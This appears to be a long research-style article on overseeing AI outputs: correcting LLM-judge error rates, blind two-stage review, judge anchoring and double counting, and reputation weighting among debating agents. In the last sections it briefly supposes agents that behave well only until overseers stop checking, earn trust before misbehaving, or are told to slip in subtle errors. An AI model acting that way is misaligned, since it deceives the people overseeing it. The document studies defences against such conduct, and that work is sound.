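Some changes are easy to notice because the provider announces them or the operator makes them, such as giving an agent a new tool. Chauvin and colleagues developed a test to detect unannounced changes. They send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token, a word or fragment of a word, in reply. The test uses the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens, which some providers return with the reply. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares their averages over two periods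 and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. At GPT-4.1's prices, running it every hour for a year would cost about $0.14. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach returned the necessary probabilities.

If this test raises an alarm, the operator should measure the source again on real tasks. Before interpreting the result, the operator needs to know how much it varies when the model hasn't changed. A null test, as Kaplan calls it, measures this by comparing two samples from the same model as though they came from different versions. The operator should also work out how large a change the test could miss, because a test on 50 outputs may not distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 6% one.

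A fixed set of test tasks makes results comparable over time, but if the tasks are public, later models may be trained on them. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) therefore recommends using fresh tasks alongside the fixed ones. If a source improves only on the old tasks, the operator shouldn't count that as a better record.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

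Checking outcomes independently is expensive, so a company may have confirmed outcomes for only a few hundred outputs from each model and an LLM judge's verdicts on thousands more. The share of outputs that the judge passes can be far from the model's accuracy, though the company may be tempted to treat them as the same. In Fiedler's study, the judge Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma 3's law answers, although only 33% were correct.

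In this part, a correct output counts as positive. Sensitivity is therefore the share of correct outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of defective outputs that it rejects. The outputs it passes include correct ones and defective ones that it missed:

share passed = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for accuracy gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

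accuracy = (share passed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to LLM judges and estimates their sensitivity and specificity from outputs with known labels. The correction divides by *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If J is 0.5, a 10-point difference in accuracy between two models produces only a 5-point difference in the shares of outputs the judge passes. Dividing by J recovers the full difference but also enlarges any error. If J is 0.1, a 2-point error in the share passed becomes a 20-point error in the estimated accuracy.

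The correction also fails if the judge passes everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which the judge reported no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. When the judge rejects nothing, the formula gives an accuracy of 100% or more, so the company can find out about missed defects only through independent checks.

### Why a blind judge still needs separate statistics

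Hiding the source doesn't stop a judge from finding one model's defects harder to spot than another's. Suppose two models are both 70% accurate. The judge passes 90% of correct outputs from each, but rejects 80% of the first model's defective outputs and only 60% of the second's:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.8 | 0.6 |
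| Youden's J | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Share the judge passes | 69% | 75% |
| Accuracy using each model's own correction | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy using the first model's correction for both | 70% | 78.6% |

Applying the first model's correction to both creates an 8.6-point gap between equally good models, which is larger than the 6-point gap in the uncorrected pass rates. The company can avoid this only if it has measured the judge's errors on both models and the people or software analysing the verdicts know which model produced each output. The judge itself doesn't need to know.

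Fiedler studied this problem on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, with answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges saw each question and the model's reasoning, but not the model's name or final answer letter, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judges' errors and the rest to estimate the models' accuracy.

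In biology, Gemma 3 was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, so Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points. These are the estimates from the two judges, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Youden's J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Youden's J on Qwen's answers | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3's lead, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Lead with Qwen's correction for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
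| Lead with separate corrections | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Lead with PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The shared correction put the better model far behind, and its intervals excluded any lead for that model. Most of the error came from judges rejecting correct answers. Mistral Large rejected about 1% of Qwen's correct answers but 25% of Gemma 3's, so a correction based on Qwen's answers treated many of Gemma's correct answers as wrong.

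The judge Gemma 4 31B also rejected 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers, despite belonging to the same model family. This suggests the problem lay in Gemma 3's answers rather than in a single judge. A possible reason is that the judges assessed the reasoning, while Fiedler's measure of accuracy used only the final answer. A judge that rejected a correct answer for poor reasoning would then be counted as wrong. The gap might be smaller if the judge and the independent check used the same standard.

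Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections removed the false confidence, but their intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++, an alternative that also uses each model's own labels, identified the better model but overstated its lead about threefold. It starts with the accuracy found by independent checks and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the remaining outputs. The adjustment shrinks as the judge gets worse, so a low J doesn't magnify errors as it does in the Rogan-Gladen formula.

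### What to check before trusting a correction

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and the difference in J when comparing models. The report should also state whether the models share a correction. If J is low, any corrected estimate is doubtful. If the interval for the difference in J excludes zero, a shared correction is hard to defend. In biology, Mistral Large's J was 0.29 lower when judging Gemma 3 than when judging Qwen, with an interval of 0.13 to 0.46, so this check would have clearly warned against a shared correction.

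Passing the check doesn't guarantee a correct comparison. In mathematics, the two models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with Mistral Large as judge and by 5.7 with Gemma 4 31B, and both intervals excluded a tie. When two models are nearly equal, even a small difference in how accurately the judge grades them can produce a false winner.

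These checks also need more labelled outputs than a company might expect. Fiedler had about 240 labelled biology questions, but Gemma 3 got only about a quarter of them wrong, so Mistral Large's specificity on Gemma 3's answers could have been from 0.21 to 0.49. For a source with a 2% defect rate, 240 labelled outputs would include only about 5 defects. The company could label extra outputs that are likely to be defective, or plant known defects, although planted defects may be easier to spot than the source's own.

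The judge's error rates can also become outdated. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o as an evaluator and found a strong effect in eight runs in May 2026, but exactly zero effect in eight identical runs in June. The researchers attribute the change to a silent update. A fault in the set-up could also explain the zeros, although they did check the protocol and model name. An operator that suspects its judge has changed can rerun it on the outputs it has already labelled. If a source changes, however, the operator needs to label some of its new outputs, because the old ones don't show how well the judge spots the new version's mistakes.

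## Judging first and applying the record afterwards

Once a company trusts its estimate of a source's defect rate, it has to decide when to use that estimate in the review. It could add a line to the judge's prompt, such as "20% of this model's past changes were defective". Or it could let the judge finish without knowing the source, then apply the estimate in a separate step.

### How the two stages work

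In a two-stage review of the password change, the LLM judge receives the code and the test results in a new conversation, with nothing that identifies the source. It returns a verdict and its reasons, including the lines it flags as wrong. The system saves and locks both before a separate program looks up the source's defect rate, combines it with the verdict using Bayes' rule, and decides whether to block the change.

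The log should cover both stages. For two flagged changes from the earlier example, one from source A and one from source B, it might look like this:

| | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|
| Blind verdict | Flag | Flag |
| Defect rate in the source's record | 2% | 20% |
| Chance of a defect after the flag | 14% | 67% |
| Decision at the 30% threshold | Let through | Block |
| Decision without the record | Block | Block |
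| Did the record change the decision? | Yes | No |

The last row lets the company check whether the record is still accurate. The judge should flag about 57 of A's 500 changes, about 8 of them defective. If A's defect rate has risen to 6% without anyone noticing, the judge will flag about 71, about 24 of them defective. Engineers who audit the flagged changes that the program let through will then find a defect in one out of three instead of one out of seven.

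The second stage can change the decision but not the verdict, so the company can keep using the verdicts to measure how well the judge spots defects. If the company later finds that A's rate was wrong, it can recalculate the old decisions without running the judge again.

The second stage can be run by a person rather than a program, for example when a source is too new to have a reliable rate. That person should write down what they adjusted and why. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether they blocked a change because of its code or because they distrusted the model that wrote it.

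### What a past score does to a judge

Putting the record in the prompt would be simpler, but it relies on the judge to weigh the record correctly. In the largest relevant experiment, reported in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) used past scores instead of defect rates. They studied *anchoring*, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. They recount a classic demonstration in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the UN. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%.

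The researchers asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all competent but not exceptional. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. In another, the prompt also described the text as a revision, numbered the attempt and gave a "prior score". This score was random but always below 4, to imitate a system in which rejected work is revised and resubmitted. The researchers made 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 gave usable scores.

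Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the past score. The average drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. The effect averaged about 0.05 points on code reviews, compared with about 0.3 on the other kinds of text. This is mildly reassuring for a company that reviews code, although only five of the texts were code reviews.

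Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two ways to reduce a past score's influence on GPT-4.1's rating of one summary, and neither worked. The past score lowered the rating by 0.43 points under the normal prompt, by 0.63 when GPT-4.1 had to reason step by step, and by 0.46 when the prompt warned it to disregard past scores.

A judge that used past scores sensibly would react more strongly to a 1 than to a 3.9, which is only just below the pass mark. GPT-4.1 didn't do this when it rated a piece of creative writing. Its average rating fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when it saw the metadata, and the probabilities it gave to each rating were almost the same whether the past score was 1, 2, 3 or 3.9. One of three Llama models showed a weaker version of this pattern, and the other two barely reacted to the past score.

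When GPT-4.1 judged the summary, each extra point in the past score raised its new rating by about 0.27 points. After the warning, GPT-4.1 still marked the summary down for having a past score, but no longer distinguished a bad score from a nearly adequate one. A judge that treated defect rates this way would penalise any source with a record, including a good one.

These results don't show that an accurate record does harm. The best response was to ignore the past scores because they were random, but the judges didn't have that information. A judge that treated the scores as real evaluations had some reason to lower its rating. Kapetanovic and colleagues also note that earlier scores can help human raters whose individual ratings are noisy. The prompt added an attempt number with the score, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the score alone.

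The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 marketing messages that people had checked for compliance with a platform's rules. An older classifier had labelled 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these errors when it didn't see the old label and 11% when it did. On the other messages, a deliberately wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%. The warning did help on this task. With it, accuracy was 74% whether or not GPT-4.1 saw the wrong label. So a company can't assume a warning that works on one task will work on another.

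### Weighing the record against the evidence

A judge that takes a record seriously may still not combine it with what it finds in the work. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges that had to decide whether documents were up to date, using the texts and an incomplete record. When the judges saw the record, they missed problems they had caught from the texts alone. After a warning that the record was incomplete, three judges (Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude) caught most or all of these problems again, but their false alarms also rose to about the same level as without the record.

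The three judges therefore seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, instead of weighing both for each document. The experiment had only 24 pairs of documents, and Claude's improvement was not statistically significant. But if the pattern holds for defect rates, a judge might dismiss a real defect because the source has a good record, or ignore the record once the prompt mentions its limits. Using Bayes' rule avoids both errors because the calculation always includes both the record and the evidence from the text.

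Different judges may also react to the same information in opposite ways. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had AI agents answer questions after reading what six other people supposedly thought. Six LLM judges then rated each answer twice, once alone and once with those opinions in view. When the judges saw the opinions, the agents appeared more influenced by them according to some judges and less according to others, although the answers were identical. A company that measured how a line in the prompt affects one judge would have to measure it again after switching judges.

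*ProofPatch* (2026) compares putting evidence in a judge's prompt with applying it outside the judge. An LLM judge had to decide whether mathematical statements written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, meant the same as their ordinary-language versions. Some statements came with machine-checked evidence that they were false or contradictory. The judge was 84.5% accurate without this evidence and 84.0% with it in the prompt. When a separate rule used the strictest evidence to overrule the judge, it changed seven verdicts and improved five.

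The benefit was tiny, mainly because the judge had already caught 40 of the 47 statements that this evidence ruled out. The evidence was also about the work itself and close to conclusive, unlike a defect rate, which only changes how likely a defect is. Still, the rule improved more verdicts than it worsened, whereas putting evidence in the prompt didn't make the judge more accurate.

Keeping the record out of the prompt also lets the company measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and keep using those measurements as the sources' defect rates change. If the rates are in the prompt, each update could change how readily the judge flags defects, and the old measurements may no longer apply.

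### Counting the record twice

A judge that knows the source creates another problem if a later step also adjusts for the source. Suppose the judge reports the probability of a defect instead of a flag, and a program adjusts it for the source:

adjusted odds = judge's odds × (source's starting odds ÷ pool's starting odds)

In the example, the starting odds of a defect are 11 to 89 for the pool and 1 to 4 for B, which is about twice as high. A blind judge calibrated on the pool gives a flagged output a 50% chance of being defective. Doubling the judge's odds of about 1 to 1 gives 2 to 1, or 67%, which is the correct probability for B.

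Now suppose the judge saw B's name, knew its defect rate and took it into account in reporting 67%. The program still treats the 67% as a blind estimate that started from the pool's 11%. It therefore counts B's record a second time, doubling the odds from 2 to 1 to about 4 to 1, and arrives at 80% without any new evidence about the code.

Double counting makes good sources look too good as well. The correct probability for a flagged output from A is 14%. Adjusting it a second time gives 2.6%:

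| Chance that a flagged output is defective | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Blind judge, before any adjustment | 50% | 50% |
| After counting the record once | 14% | 67% |
| After counting the record twice | 2.6% | 80% |

With the 30% threshold, these errors don't change any decisions. But in the version of the example where a missed defect counts as a loss of 100, the overseer should block any output with more than about a 2.9% chance of being defective. Counting A's record twice puts A's flagged outputs just below that limit, so the program releases all of them, including 8 defective ones. The total loss rises from 1,547 to 2,200, which removes most of the benefit of knowing the source.

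A judge that never sees the source's name can still cause double counting, because it may recognise the source's style and mark the work up or down for it. The leak test from earlier is therefore useful even when the company plans to take the source into account afterwards. The record can also reach the judge through someone else's opinion. If a colleague writes "I'd be careful with this one" because of B's reputation, a judge that reads the comment has indirectly seen B's record.

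Telling an LLM that two pieces of evidence have the same origin doesn't always stop it from counting both. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave LLM judges false claims about invented people, backed by news reports. Two locally run models accepted far more of the claims when the number of reports and outlets rose from one to three, and they ignored a note that the reports were copied from a single source. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed such notes. So if an LLM carries out the second stage, a note that "this verdict already accounts for the source" may not stop it from counting the source twice.

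The company can use a judge that has seen the source without double counting if it measures how often the judge flags B's defective and good outputs while B's name is visible. Suppose the name makes the judge harsher, so that it flags 90% of B's defective outputs and 20% of its good ones. The likelihood ratio of a flag is then 4.5 instead of 8, and the chance of a defect after a flag is 53%. This calculation is correct because the lower ratio already reflects the judge's harshness towards B. But the company needs enough confirmed defects from every source, and it has to repeat the measurement whenever the information in the prompt changes.

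### Fixing the evidence before choosing

Sometimes a company can't hide the source, for instance because the judge has to read an agent's full log. It can still make the judge write down its evidence before it reaches a verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a method called Proof-Before-Preference, which has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each output's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the passages that support them. It gives no verdict yet.
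2. The system locks the notes, and the judge gives scores from 0 to 5 based only on them.
3. The system adds up the scores to choose the better output or declare a tie.

Five small open-weight models compared pairs of summaries of the same document. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was no good reason to prefer either. The researchers labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older, extractive program. In one test, the judges first saw these labels swapped, gave a verdict and then saw the correct labels.

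Judges that gave a direct verdict changed it 76% to 85% of the time after the correction. Judges using Proof-Before-Preference changed theirs only 5% to 22% of the time. Judges asked to consider the same four criteria without locking any notes still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts. They were also the most easily swayed when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The benefit seems to come from committing to the evidence rather than from having a list of criteria.

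Part of the benefit may come from ties, though. When no labels were visible, judges that gave direct verdicts almost never declared a tie, while judges that used Proof-Before-Preference declared one for 82% to 94% of the pairs. A judge that calls two equal summaries a tie has little reason to change its verdict when the labels change. That is the right behaviour, but it means the test shows less about how the method would work when one output is better.

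It's also unclear how much the labels caused the direct judges to change their verdicts. False labels alone barely moved these judges towards the summary the labels favoured. The judges may have revised so often partly because a correction suggested their first answer was wrong. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and the labels stayed in view during all three steps. Their results are a reason to fix the evidence first when the source is visible, but they don't show that doing so works as well as hiding the source.

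A judge can also ignore the evidence it has written down. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had judges label claims as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence. The judges often chose "supported" or "refuted" for claims that the benchmark labels as conflicting. When Xu had them list the evidence for and against each claim in one conversation and give the verdict in another, with the list in view, GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of one-sided verdicts on these claims fell from 29% to 18%. Two of the other three judges improved by less.

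GPT-5.6 Terra still gave 27 one-sided verdicts, and in 18 of them its own list contained evidence for the other side. The share of claims with one-sided evidence that it wrongly called conflicting also rose from 9% to 20%. The benchmark's labels are doubtful, since two people who checked 20 claims agreed on only half of them. But a list that contradicts the verdict is a problem whichever label is right, and a company can check for such contradictions automatically before accepting a verdict.

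Based on these results, Xu proposes that systems separate giving a verdict from authorising a decision based on it, as the two-stage design does. Xu hasn't tested whether this improves a working system.

### NASA's second look at the team

NASA has used a two-stage review for research proposals since 2020. According to NASA's *Standards for Dual-Anonymous Peer Review* (2023), each team submits an anonymous proposal and a separate document that describes its members, expertise and facilities. The panel first grades the proposal on its scientific merit, relevance and cost. A monitor attends the meeting and can stop any discussion of who the authors might be.

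Once the panel has finalised all its grades and written evaluations, it receives the second document only for proposals with a realistic chance of selection. This keeps reviewers from learning who wrote the rejected proposals, which they might see again in a later year. The panel then rates the team as "Uniquely Qualified", "Qualified" or "Not Qualified", and NASA expects almost all teams to be "Qualified". The panel may not change the proposal's grade at this stage, but NASA staff can still recommend against funding a strong proposal if the team isn't qualified to carry it out.

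That is stricter than the computer science conference described earlier, where reviewers could revise their scores after seeing the authors' names. NASA's second stage is more demanding for programmes that depend on special facilities. Officials must decide before the review how much weight the second rating will carry, and must explain in writing how both ratings affected each decision. The two-stage design for AI outputs likewise fixes the formula in advance and logs its effect.

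NASA's web page *Dual Anonymous Peer Review (DAPR)* compares about 4,500 proposals from before dual-anonymous review was introduced with about 1,000 from after, in three programmes. Success rates hardly changed for large research universities and non-academic institutions, but more than doubled for smaller institutions that rarely receive NASA funding. Of the reviewers who answered a survey, 89% agreed that the procedure had kept discussions on the science.

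It's hard to know how much of the change in success rates the new procedure caused, because NASA didn't randomly assign proposals to the old and new reviews, and other things may have changed over the years. The figures also don't show whether NASA now funds better research. The second stage mostly checks whether a team has what it needs, so it doesn't test combining a grade with a past failure rate. NASA's experience shows that a large organisation can separate the two judgments, and that most of its reviewers like working this way.

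### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic examiners face a problem closer to that of AI overseers, because they often need the information that biases them. A fingerprint examiner must eventually compare the print from a crime scene with the suspect's. But an examiner who sees the suspect's print first may find matching features in a smudge that they would otherwise have called unreadable.

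Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) proposed *linear sequential unmasking* in *Context Management Toolbox*. The examiner studies the crime-scene print and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the method limits how far examiners may change their first analysis and requires them to document any changes. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on working in this order after it wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield. Investigators had found that circular reasoning played a role in that error.

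*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) later extended the approach to expert decisions in general. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* lists LSU-E's three criteria for ordering information: how biasing, how objective and how relevant it is. By these criteria, a code judge should see the task description and test results first. A model's defect rate may be objective and relevant, but it should come late because it could bias the judge.

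Learning about someone's record before judging the evidence can bias the judgment. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a criminal's face with the faces of three possible matches, all innocent. The experimenters told them that one of the three, chosen at random, had committed similar crimes before. Participants judged that person's face as more similar to the criminal's and picked that person as the match more often.

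The criminal record affected how similar the faces looked to participants, as well as whom they accused. This is a strong reason to have judges commit to a verdict before they learn the source, because if a record has changed how a judge reads the evidence, it is hard to work out later what the judge would have seen without it. But the records in this experiment, like the random past scores, were uninformative, so the experiment doesn't measure how people would use accurate ones.

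### Delay and missing context

Looking up a defect rate and applying a formula takes almost no time, so a two-stage review by an LLM judge needn't be much slower than an ordinary one. Adding steps to the judgment itself adds more overhead. Proof-Before-Preference needs several calls in a row, and Tapwal and colleagues expect the overhead to be modest but didn't measure it. The delay is longer with human reviewers. NASA's panels have to finish grading every proposal before they can look at any team, and the agency tells officials to schedule extra time for the more demanding version of the second stage.

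A more serious drawback is that some evidence is hard to interpret without its context. A radiologist who is told that a patient fell on their left wrist knows where to look for a fracture. *Decision-making at the crime scene* reports that Dror and Kukucka want investigators to form a first impression of a crime scene before they hear anything about the case, but says it is unclear how this could work in practice.

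AI judges can also do much worse without the right context. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, judges gave high ratings to 97.5% of correct answers when they could see the benchmark's reference answer, but to only 73.3% when they couldn't. A reference answer doesn't reveal who wrote the work, so there is no reason to withhold it from a blind judge. A company that strips down a prompt to hide the source should check that it hasn't accidentally removed useful context like this.

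Sometimes the useful context reveals the source. In Google's experiment with anonymous authors, some reviewers needed the author's name to check whether the author had permission to make the change. A program can often check such a fact and pass on only the result, such as "the author may edit this file". An agent's log is harder to anonymise, because the agent's commands and tools may identify it.

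In that case, the judge can give one verdict on the code alone and a second after reading the log. The company keeps both and records what in the log caused any change. It can apply the source's defect rate to the first verdict as usual. The second verdict requires error rates measured when the judge can see the log, because the judge may have worked out which agent wrote the code.

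## When the source can respond to its record

The worked example so far assumes that each source's defect rate is fixed. But a developer may test its model less once customers trust it, and an agent could behave well only until the overseer stops checking. A record can also mislead because an overseer looks hardest at the sources it already distrusts.

### How trust removes the reason for care

In the example, an overseer that knew source A's 2% defect rate accepted all of A's outputs, even the flagged ones. This wasted 330 hours in total, compared with 421 for blind review.

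An overseer that uses the record accepts A's good and defective outputs alike. A blind overseer accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the defective ones. If A's developer fixes a defect before submission, the output's chance of acceptance therefore rises by 70 percentage points under blind review, but doesn't rise when the overseer uses the record.

Suppose the developer responds by cutting back on testing, and A's defect rate rises to 5%. The record comes to reflect the new rate, but 5% is still just below the rate at which A's flags are worth acting on, so the overseer keeps accepting everything. The total loss is now 435 hours, compared with 421 under blind review if the developer had kept testing. Blind review might have given it reason to, because preventing those 15 extra defects would have got about 10 more outputs accepted. If the developer would have cut back anyway, the two arrangements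 lose almost the same number of hours.

A weak source can also lose its incentive to be careful. When a missed defect carries a loss of 100, an overseer that knows each source's record blocks everything from source B, which has a 20% defect rate. B's developer would have to bring that rate below about 12% before the overseer accepted any of B's output, so a smaller improvement brings the developer no benefit.

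### Taylor and Yildirim's model

*Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation* (Taylor and Yildirim, 2011) analyses this trade-off. An agent works on a project, and an evaluator sees an imperfect signal of its quality before accepting or rejecting it. The evaluator chooses beforehand between informed review, in which she can see the agent's ability, and blind review, but she can't commit to a standard for acceptance.

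An ideal standard would both select good projects and reward effort. But by the time a project reaches the evaluator, the agent has already done the work, so she has reason to consider only whether the project is good. Taylor and Yildirim show that under informed review she therefore requires less evidence than the ideal standard would for a high-ability agent's project, and more for a low-ability agent's.

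The overseer in the example has the same problem. It might want to warn A's developer that it will block flagged outputs. But when one arrives, there is an 86% chance that it's good, so the overseer lets it through. A blind overseer can't make that exception because it doesn't know which outputs are A's.

Blind review applies one standard to everyone. This often gives agents better incentives, but it ignores information that would help the evaluator select projects. Which policy she prefers depends on three conditions:

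| | Blind review is better when | Informed review is better when |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of the agents | Most are strong | Most are weak |
| What an agent gains from acceptance | A lot | Little |
| Signal of quality | Precise | Imprecise |

If most agents are strong, most projects would be acceptable with some effort, and the main danger is that the agents stop making that effort. If most are weak, the evaluator needs as much help as possible to find the good projects.

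The gain from acceptance probably matters because an agent with a lot at stake will try much harder when effort improves its chances. An agent with little at stake won't try hard under either policy, so the evaluator may as well use everything she knows to select projects.

A precise signal already shows whether the project is good, so the evaluator loses little by not knowing the agent's ability. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a strong judge doesn't need to know the source.

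A judge's precision also affects who submits work. *On Publication, Refereeing, and Working Hard* (Baghestanian and Popov, 2015) presents a model of academic publishing in which less precise refereeing makes authors of intermediate ability work less hard and attracts more submissions from less able authors. A more accurate judge could therefore improve the outputs a company receives, as well as catch more of the bad ones.

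Taylor and Yildirim also apply their model to character evidence in criminal trials. If jurors convicted people with criminal records on weak evidence and acquitted everyone else despite strong evidence, neither group would gain much by obeying the law. This is a reason to keep past crimes out of evidence, and it is separate from the Supreme Court's worry that jurors would give them too much weight.

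An operator may be able to avoid the trade-off, because it is easier to commit a program to a standard than a person. For example, the program could block half of A's flagged outputs at random. It would accept 95% of A's good outputs and 60% of its defective ones, so fixing a defect would raise the chance of acceptance by 35 percentage points. If that incentive is enough to keep A's defect rate at 2%, the total loss is about 376 hours, which is less than under blind review. This works only if the developer believes that the operator won't quietly change the program when it blocks something good.

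### Which parts apply to a model and which to its developer

The incentives in this model fit a developer better than a deployed AI. A developer earns money when customers accept its AI's work, and it decides how much to spend on testing. A fixed checkpoint's record of accepted and rejected outputs can't affect what it writes next unless its prompt, memory or tools give it information about that record.

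However, the record can affect later checkpoints through training. A developer might reward a model whenever the overseer accepts its output. If the overseer accepts everything from a trusted model, good and defective outputs earn the same reward, so training does not favour the good ones. This can happen even if the model does not want a good reputation. A simple remedy is to use the two-stage review described earlier, basing the reward on the blind verdict and using the record only to decide what to do with the output.

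A model trained on one judge's verdicts may learn what that judge likes instead of how to do the task. FERDI's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* describes a similar problem among state employees in China. In an experiment, employees who were uncertain about who would evaluate them made less effort to influence a particular evaluator, and their performance improved. A company could similarly choose the judge at random from several models, although an experiment with employees can't show how well this would work in training.

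Developers can also respond to a poor record without improving quality, for example by releasing the model's successor under a new name. If the overseer that blocks everything from B assumes the pooled defect rate of 11% for unfamiliar sources, B's developer can get unflagged outputs accepted just by renaming B. The overseer can remove most of this advantage by basing its initial estimate for each new model on the record of the developer's earlier models.

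A developer may also try to influence what the record measures. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) models an agent that can choose whether to tell its evaluator that a metric is available. The agent prefers to reveal metrics that separate the hardest tasks from the rest and to conceal metrics that separate the easiest. This makes sense if the evaluator excuses failures on hard tasks and gives less credit for success on easy ones. A coding model's developer might therefore report which changes involved difficult security work but not which ones only corrected spelling.

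The agent may also prefer to reveal a metric with noise added. Wang and colleagues show that this can leave both sides better off than full concealment, so an operator shouldn't always reject a developer's imperfect data. But the operator should record the type and difficulty of each task itself if it can.

### Weighting agents by reputation

Debates among AI agents give the clearest test of how well track records work when sources may be hostile. Anonymous debate gives every agent's answer equal weight, while a reputation system gives more weight to agents that have done well before.

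Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested such a system on teams of five small models. The researchers instructed three of the five to introduce subtle errors. Every agent started with the same credibility score, such as 0.5. After each question, the system rated the team's answer from −1 to 1, estimated how much each agent had contributed to it, and updated the scores:

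new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × rating)

Suppose an agent with a score of 0.5 contributed 0.4 of an answer that got the worst rating, −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, its score would fall to 0.5 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.4. The system would then give that agent's next answer less weight.

The contribution scores usually helped. On school mathematics problems, they raised the accuracy of one team of Qwen2.5 agents from 65% to 75.5%, even though most of the team was trying to mislead it. But one team of Mistral agents lost 7 points on research questions. Ebrahimi and colleagues hid the scores from the agents to prevent gaming.

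Corrupting a central scorekeeper would corrupt every record at once. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent instead keeps its own estimates of how reliable the others are. Each agent must then be able to tell the others apart, so this design can't be combined with anonymous debate.

The adversarial agents on Ebrahimi's teams were told to introduce errors throughout, so their past behaviour was a good guide to what they would do next. A harder case is an agent that earns trust before it misbehaves. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed for this case, which checks each agent's current answer as well as its history. In an example from the paper, three trusted agents submit a wrong answer to a geometry problem and seven others submit the right one. If reputation alone sets the weight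 of each vote, the wrong answer wins whenever the three trusted agents together outweigh the other seven.

MiniRep estimates the quality of each answer from its agreement with other answers and from the verdict of a small language model that isn't shown which agent or model wrote it. A separate step then combines this estimate with the agent's record, much like the second stage of a two-stage review. That step does use the source's identity, partly to limit the influence of several copies of the same model. If ten identical agents make the same mistake, an overseer that can't tell they are copies might count their answers as independent evidence.

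The researchers used groups of ten agents, with up to three corrupted in some runs. They compared MiniRep with seven simpler methods, including an equal vote and several that weight agents by their history. The table shows the best of the seven for each measure and the type of method it was:

| | Best simpler method, honest agents | MiniRep, honest agents | Best simpler method, some corrupted | MiniRep, some corrupted |
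|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 59.25% (equal vote) | 66.75% | 54.37% (history) | 61.95% |
| Python programming | 79.50% (equal vote) | 77.75% | 77.92% (history) | 78.15% |
| Labelling emotions, exact match | 21.50% (history) | 21.75% | 19.59% (history) | 21.16% |
| Labelling emotions, partial credit | 36.42% (equal vote) | 34.42% | 34.87% (history) | 33.94% |

When all the agents were honest, an equal vote was the best of the simpler methods on three of the four measures. When some were corrupted, a history-based method was best on all four. This suggests records are more useful for limiting the influence of bad agents than for weighting the votes of honest ones.

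An equal vote may have done well among honest agents because the history-based methods made poor use of the agents' records. Beta Reputation, the best of these methods on three measures when some agents were corrupted, weights each agent in proportion to its estimated success rate. An agent with a 90% success rate therefore gets only 1.5 times the weight of one with a 60% success rate. For yes-or-no questions with independent errors, Bayes' rule weights each agent in proportion to the logarithm of the odds that it is right, which gives the stronger agent about 5.4 times the weight of the weaker one.

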